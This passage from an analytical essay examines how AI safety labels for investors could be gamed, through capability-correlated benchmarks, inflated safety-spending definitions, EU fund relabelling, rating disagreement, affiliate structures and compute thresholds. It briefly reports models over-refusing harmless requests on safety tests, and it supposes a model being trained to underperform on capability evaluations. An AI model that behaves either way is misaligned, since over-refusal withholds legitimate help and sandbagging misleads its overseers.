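This gives 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears more honest. In the data, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual success correlated with it at only 0.20.

A safety property that correlates highly with ability can still be valuable. Patients, for example, are better off with a chatbot that knows more medicine. But a label based on that property would reward laboratories for something they were going to do anyway. The method is also less fair to research on supervising very capable AI, which may need hard questions even if those questions measure ability. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good.

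Later research has found further problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that tests of the same kind of safety often ranked the models differently. The marking method predicted agreement between tests better than the subject did, particularly when another AI model did the marking. Models that refused dangerous requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The main patterns held for both models released before October 2024 and those released after.

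One of their examples is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Models ranked by accuracy on BBQ fell in an order closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other tests of bias. Yet BBQ is often the only bias score that companies publish with a new commercial model. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting one version of BBQ as a safety measure, because scores on that version had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

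A score can even reward a model that makes no judgement at all. R-Judge gives a model records of AI agents' actions and asks it to pick out the unsafe ones. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In the R-Judge benchmark, 52.7 per cent of the cases are unsafe, so a program that labels every case unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this was higher than the scores of five of the 21 models it tested.

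Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three tests of agent safety. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task a model completes. On R-Judge it came last at recognising harmless records, calling 96 per cent of them unsafe. A weak model may look safe on AgentHarm because it can't finish the task. A laboratory that wanted a label could choose the test on which its model scored best. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test, and they don't claim that tests of different behaviour ought to agree. But their results are a good reason not to give an investment a single safety score.

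Newer tests haven't settled whether capability makes models safer either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence from several tests that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues review 210 safety tests and recommend stating what each one can't measure. An investment label could apply that advice by showing several results side by side, although savers would probably find this harder to use than a single rating shown as a row of globes.

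### From 5 to 20 per cent without any new safety work

A rule based on spending would be just as easy to manipulate. The invented laboratory spends $10 billion a year, 5 per cent of it on safety under a narrow definition of safety work. It could report 20 per cent by widening the definition.

| Spending | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Research on dangerous behaviour, and outside testing | $500 million | $500 million |
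| Training models to follow instructions | Not counted | $600 million |
| Reducing factual errors | Not counted | $400 million |
| Protecting data centres and model weights | Not counted | $300 million |
| Running standard tests on every new model | Not counted | $200 million |
| Total reported as safety | $500 million (5%) | $2,000 million (20%) |

A laboratory could label its spending on instruction-following, factual accuracy and security as safety spending, and it could defend each label. Models that follow instructions cause fewer accidents, factual errors can hurt people, and thieves could misuse stolen model weights. But customers pay for obedient and accurate models, so the laboratory would have done the first two kinds of work without a label. Security is harder to classify because stopping a theft could prevent a catastrophe, but the laboratory also has a business reason to guard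 its most valuable property.

An existing accounting rule would fix part of this. A company that changes an accounting policy normally has to restate the previous year's figures on the new basis. Under that rule, the laboratory would report 20 per cent for both years, and investors would see that nothing had changed. An outside auditor could also check a sample of projects against a fixed list of activities. A $5 million audit would be 0.05 per cent of the laboratory's spending. The harder problem is finding auditors who understand the research, don't depend on the laboratory for their income and can keep its secrets.

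Even honest accounts wouldn't show what an investor's money had achieved. Suppose a laboratory sells $500 million of "safety bonds" and promises to spend every dollar on safety research. An auditor confirms that it does, but the laboratory moves the $500 million of revenue that used to pay for that research into training. Safety spending hasn't changed. Money is interchangeable, as it is with loans to weapons makers, so the bonds have in effect paid for $500 million of extra training.

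The bond's buyers could insist that total safety spending rise by $500 million, to $1 billion. This would work if the laboratory's budgets were otherwise steady. But if it was about to triple all of them, it would have spent $1.5 billion on safety anyway, and the condition wouldn't change its spending. No auditor can establish what the laboratory would otherwise have done. An evaluation firm can't use the trick in this form because it has no training budget to enlarge. That is a strong reason to give safety labels only to organisations that don't train frontier models.

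### Europe's sustainable funds

Fund managers choose their own category under the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), which has set different disclosure requirements for each category since March 2021. Article 9 covers funds with sustainable investment as their objective, Article 8 covers funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 6 covers the rest. Lawmakers wrote these as disclosure rules, but much of the industry marketed Article 8 and Article 9 classifications as marks of quality.

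Managers moved 315 funds up from Article 6 to Article 8 in the third quarter of 2022 and 85 in the fourth, according to Morningstar figures cited by EFAMA, the European fund industry's association. Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2023) reports that more than 260 followed in early 2023. Some of these funds may have changed their holdings to qualify, but the counts don't show how many changed only their paperwork.

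The top category then shrank abruptly. In 2022 the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, made clear that Article 9 funds should hold only sustainable investments, apart from cash and assets used for hedging. From September to the end of the year, managers moved 307 funds down to Article 8. Morningstar put their assets at €175 billion, or 40 per cent of the Article 9 category. Yet in April 2023 the European Commission said there would be no minimum requirements for sustainable investments, which left managers free to set their own standard again.

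Many managers had picked the most attractive category that a vague rule seemed to allow, and gave it up when the regulator interpreted the rule strictly. That wasn't necessarily fraud. By the third quarter of 2026, Article 8 and 9 funds held 58 per cent of EU fund assets, according to Morningstar, so a saver learns little from knowing that a fund belongs to this group.

Between 2018 and 2024, managers also added an environmental, social or governance (ESG) term to the names of 1,834 EU funds, about 2.5 per cent of the total (Amzallag, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025). In May 2024 ESMA published guidelines requiring at least 80 per cent of such a fund's investments to match the claim in its name. Funds with environmental names must also exclude many fossil fuel companies. A fund with "sustainable" in its name must also put a meaningful amount into sustainable investments, which ESMA later said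 meant at least half.

Managers could comply by changing either a fund's portfolio or its name. ESMA examined 1,000 notices to shareholders from 25 large fund managers. The managers had renamed 64 per cent of the funds and updated the investment policies of 56 per cent, according to Investment Executive's *Fund industry responds to anti-greenwashing efforts*. In ESMA's wider sample, the number of funds with ESG terms in their names fell from 4,000 in early 2024 to 3,300 in the third quarter of 2025 (ESMA (2026)).

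Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that most of the renamed funds dropped every ESG term, but half of those adopted other wording. A manager who can't call a fund "sustainable" may still find a word that suggests it. Regulators who reserved the phrase "safe AI" could expect managers to call their funds "trusted AI" or "AI for humanity" instead.

The guidelines seem to have made fund names more informative. Ludwig, Mazzacurati and Piazza (2025) found that funds with more fossil fuel holdings were more likely to drop the terms, and that funds that kept them cut their fossil fuel share faster than other funds did. But IPE reports that, according to the study, the trend had begun before the guidelines, and part of the difference came from investors moving their money rather than managers changing the portfolio.

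The EU plans to replace Articles 8 and 9 with three labels: Sustainable, Transition and ESG Basics. Its member governments and parliament provisionally agreed on these on 19 November 2026 (Loyens & Loeff, *SFDR 2.0*, 2026). A fund will have to put at least 70 per cent of its money into investments that fit its label and avoid certain harmful industries. Only labelled funds may make sustainability claims in their names and advertising. Managers of funds sold only to professional investors can opt out of the labels. The rules will apply two years after they become law.

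Managers can design funds to meet new thresholds. According to William Fry's *SFDR 2.0* (2026), a Sustainable fund will automatically pass the 70 per cent test if it puts at least 20 per cent of its money into activities on the EU's official green list. A fossil fuel company can count towards a Transition fund if it spends at least 20 per cent of its capital expenditure on such activities, raises that share over time and has a plan to cut its emissions. The EU took years to write the list, which sets technical criteria for each activity. Without such a list, a 20 per cent test for AI would admit the invented laboratory as soon as the laboratory adopted the broader definition of safety.

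### Ratings that disagree and names that sell

Outside ratings would take the decision away from the laboratory, but raters may disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas major agencies' credit ratings have a correlation above 0.9.

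"Aggregate Confusion", a study of environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, traced 56 per cent of the disagreement between rating agencies to measurement, because agencies used different indicators for the same thing. One agency might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. A further 38 per cent came from scope, because some agencies rated subjects that others left out. The weight each agency gave to the subjects explained only 6 per cent. Raters of AI companies would therefore have to agree on how to measure each danger as well as on which dangers matter, and measurement is where the safety tests are weakest.

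Two ratings of AI companies from July 2025 ranked Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded Google DeepMind C− and Meta D. SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave Meta 22 per cent for risk management and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. The two organisations were measuring somewhat different things, but a fund that wanted to own Meta could justify the investment by citing SaferAI's rating.

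A company may not need a good rating if investors respond to its name. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose by an average of 74 per cent more than expected. The gain was about the same however much business they did on the internet. These were small companies in an extraordinary boom, so a large laboratory that adds "safe" to its name is unlikely to gain as much.

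Fund names are a closer comparison. In *Changing Names with Style* (2005), Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Rau studied American funds that renamed themselves after a fashionable investment style. Over the following year, these funds attracted about 28 per cent more new money than expected, but their returns did not improve. The extra inflow was similar whether or not a fund's holdings matched its new name.

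### What has the United States punished?

American authorities have prosecuted false claims about AI, but mainly ones that exaggerated its usefulness. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. It found that Delphia had falsely claimed to use AI and its clients' data to predict which companies would succeed, and that Global Predictions could not support its claim to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings, and no court tested the evidence.

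The case of Nate, a shopping app, involved far more money. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand. Prosecutors put the true rate of automation at effectively zero. These were allegations for a court to decide, whereas the SEC's settlements contained findings.

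Private investors also sue over misleading statements about AI. Strauss and colleagues count seven such class actions in the United States in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in roughly the first nine months of 2025. A lawsuit doesn't prove that anyone lied, and the increase may partly reflect that more companies were talking about AI each year.

Authorities could check whether an app used AI or human workers, but they would struggle to prove that a laboratory lied when it reported 20 per cent of its spending as safety, unless the law first defined safety. The penalty would also have to be large. A false label that cut a laboratory's interest rate by 0.1 percentage points on $10 billion of debt would save it $10 million a year. If authorities caught one cheat in ten, the fine would have to exceed $100 million for each year of cheating to make lying unprofitable on average.

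With liability of that size, even honest companies might avoid the label for fear of a mistake. Moreira Tomei and colleagues suggest that insurance would also make safety-washing less attractive. An insurer that accepts a false account of a laboratory's risks may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to investigate. This works only for harm that insurers are willing to cover, and they are least likely to cover a catastrophe.

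### Contracts instead of shares

If a rule restricted the purchase of shares in frontier laboratories, investors could fund them in other ways. For example, a cloud company could supply $1 billion of compute now in return for a tenth of the laboratory's revenue over the next ten years. The company would gain from the laboratory's success much as a shareholder does. Suppliers already combine investment and compute sales in the circular deals described earlier.

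Technology companies have used licences to similar effect. In 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid the AI start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models, and hired most of its staff. Google reached a similar agreement with Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Such contracts can look like ordinary business. According to Strauss and colleagues, American listed companies that announced AI news on Form 8-K mostly reported commercial agreements such as licences and compute commitments.

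The best counter-measure is a look-through rule, which classifies a deal by its economic effect instead of its legal form. Britain's competition authority took a similar approach with Inflection when it decided that the licence and the hiring together amounted to a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal. An investment rule could cover any contract in which the payment depends on the laboratory's success or a customer pays far in advance.

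Rules that cover early payments to laboratories would also burden ordinary customers, such as a hospital group that prepays for two years of access to a model. An exemption for small contracts would spare most of these customers, but regulators would still have to read the large contracts, and each decision could take months.

### Moving the work to an affiliate

A laboratory could also put its safety team into a separate company. Suppose it creates "Safe Systems Ltd", transfers the $500 million of safety research to it and keeps the training runs. Safe Systems does only safety work, so it qualifies for a label and raises $500 million from labelled funds. The accounts are cleaner than with the safety bond, but the effect is the same, because the laboratory no longer has to pay for the research and can spend the money on training.

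The laboratory could instead keep its label and copy Hanwha by moving the training into a separate company, which would sell the finished models back to it.

Regulators could prevent both by treating companies under common control as one company, as accountants do when they consolidate a group's accounts. But a laboratory can control a company without owning it, for example by supplying all its compute or buying everything it makes. A stronger rule would also treat two companies as one when either depends on the other for more than half of its revenue or compute.

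The stronger rule could hurt the firms that a safety label is meant to help. If an evaluation firm earned 60 per cent of its revenue from one laboratory, the rule would treat it as part of that laboratory and classify it as high-risk. Regulators could exempt evaluators that publish their results and let no customer control their conclusions, but somebody would have to check that independence every year. The rule would at least give evaluators a reason to find more customers, which would make them more independent.

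### Staying below the compute line

Companies often stop just short of a legal threshold. French employers take on extra duties when they reach 50 workers, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found a sharp drop in the number of firms at that size. Similarly, if the threshold for an AI model were 10²⁶ training calculations, a developer could end the training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵. The model would lose little capability, because it would be trained with only 1 per cent less compute.

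A company could also split training between affiliates. One might train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ calculations and another might continue with 6 × 10²⁵ more, so that neither crosses the compute threshold although the finished model does. California's SB 53 closes part of this gap by counting the original training together with the developer's later changes. EU guidance generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model if the changes use more than a third of the original compute.

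Another method is distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the answers of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models trained on about 800,000 examples, many of them generated by its much larger R1 model. A developer could keep the large model in one company and sell the small ones from another. A rule could add the compute used to train the larger model to the smaller one's total. But many developers train on text from other companies' models, sometimes without knowing it, and could not calculate that total.

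A fixed line also weakens without any cheating. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model after t months with

$$C(t) = 10^{26} \times 2^{-t/8}$$

After two years this comes to 1.25 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the original. The estimate is uncertain, but DeepSeek succeeded below the threshold at which the American outbound rule bans investment, which shows that the problem is real.

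Regulators could lower the compute threshold each year and add a test of what models can do, so that a dangerous model would count even if its training took little compute. Capability tests are expensive, though, and a developer might train its model to do badly on them. Lowering the threshold would also cover more universities and start-ups, many with harmless products. A venture fund that expects to hold its shares for ten years would have to guess whether a company classed as safe today would still be classed as safe when the fund sold.
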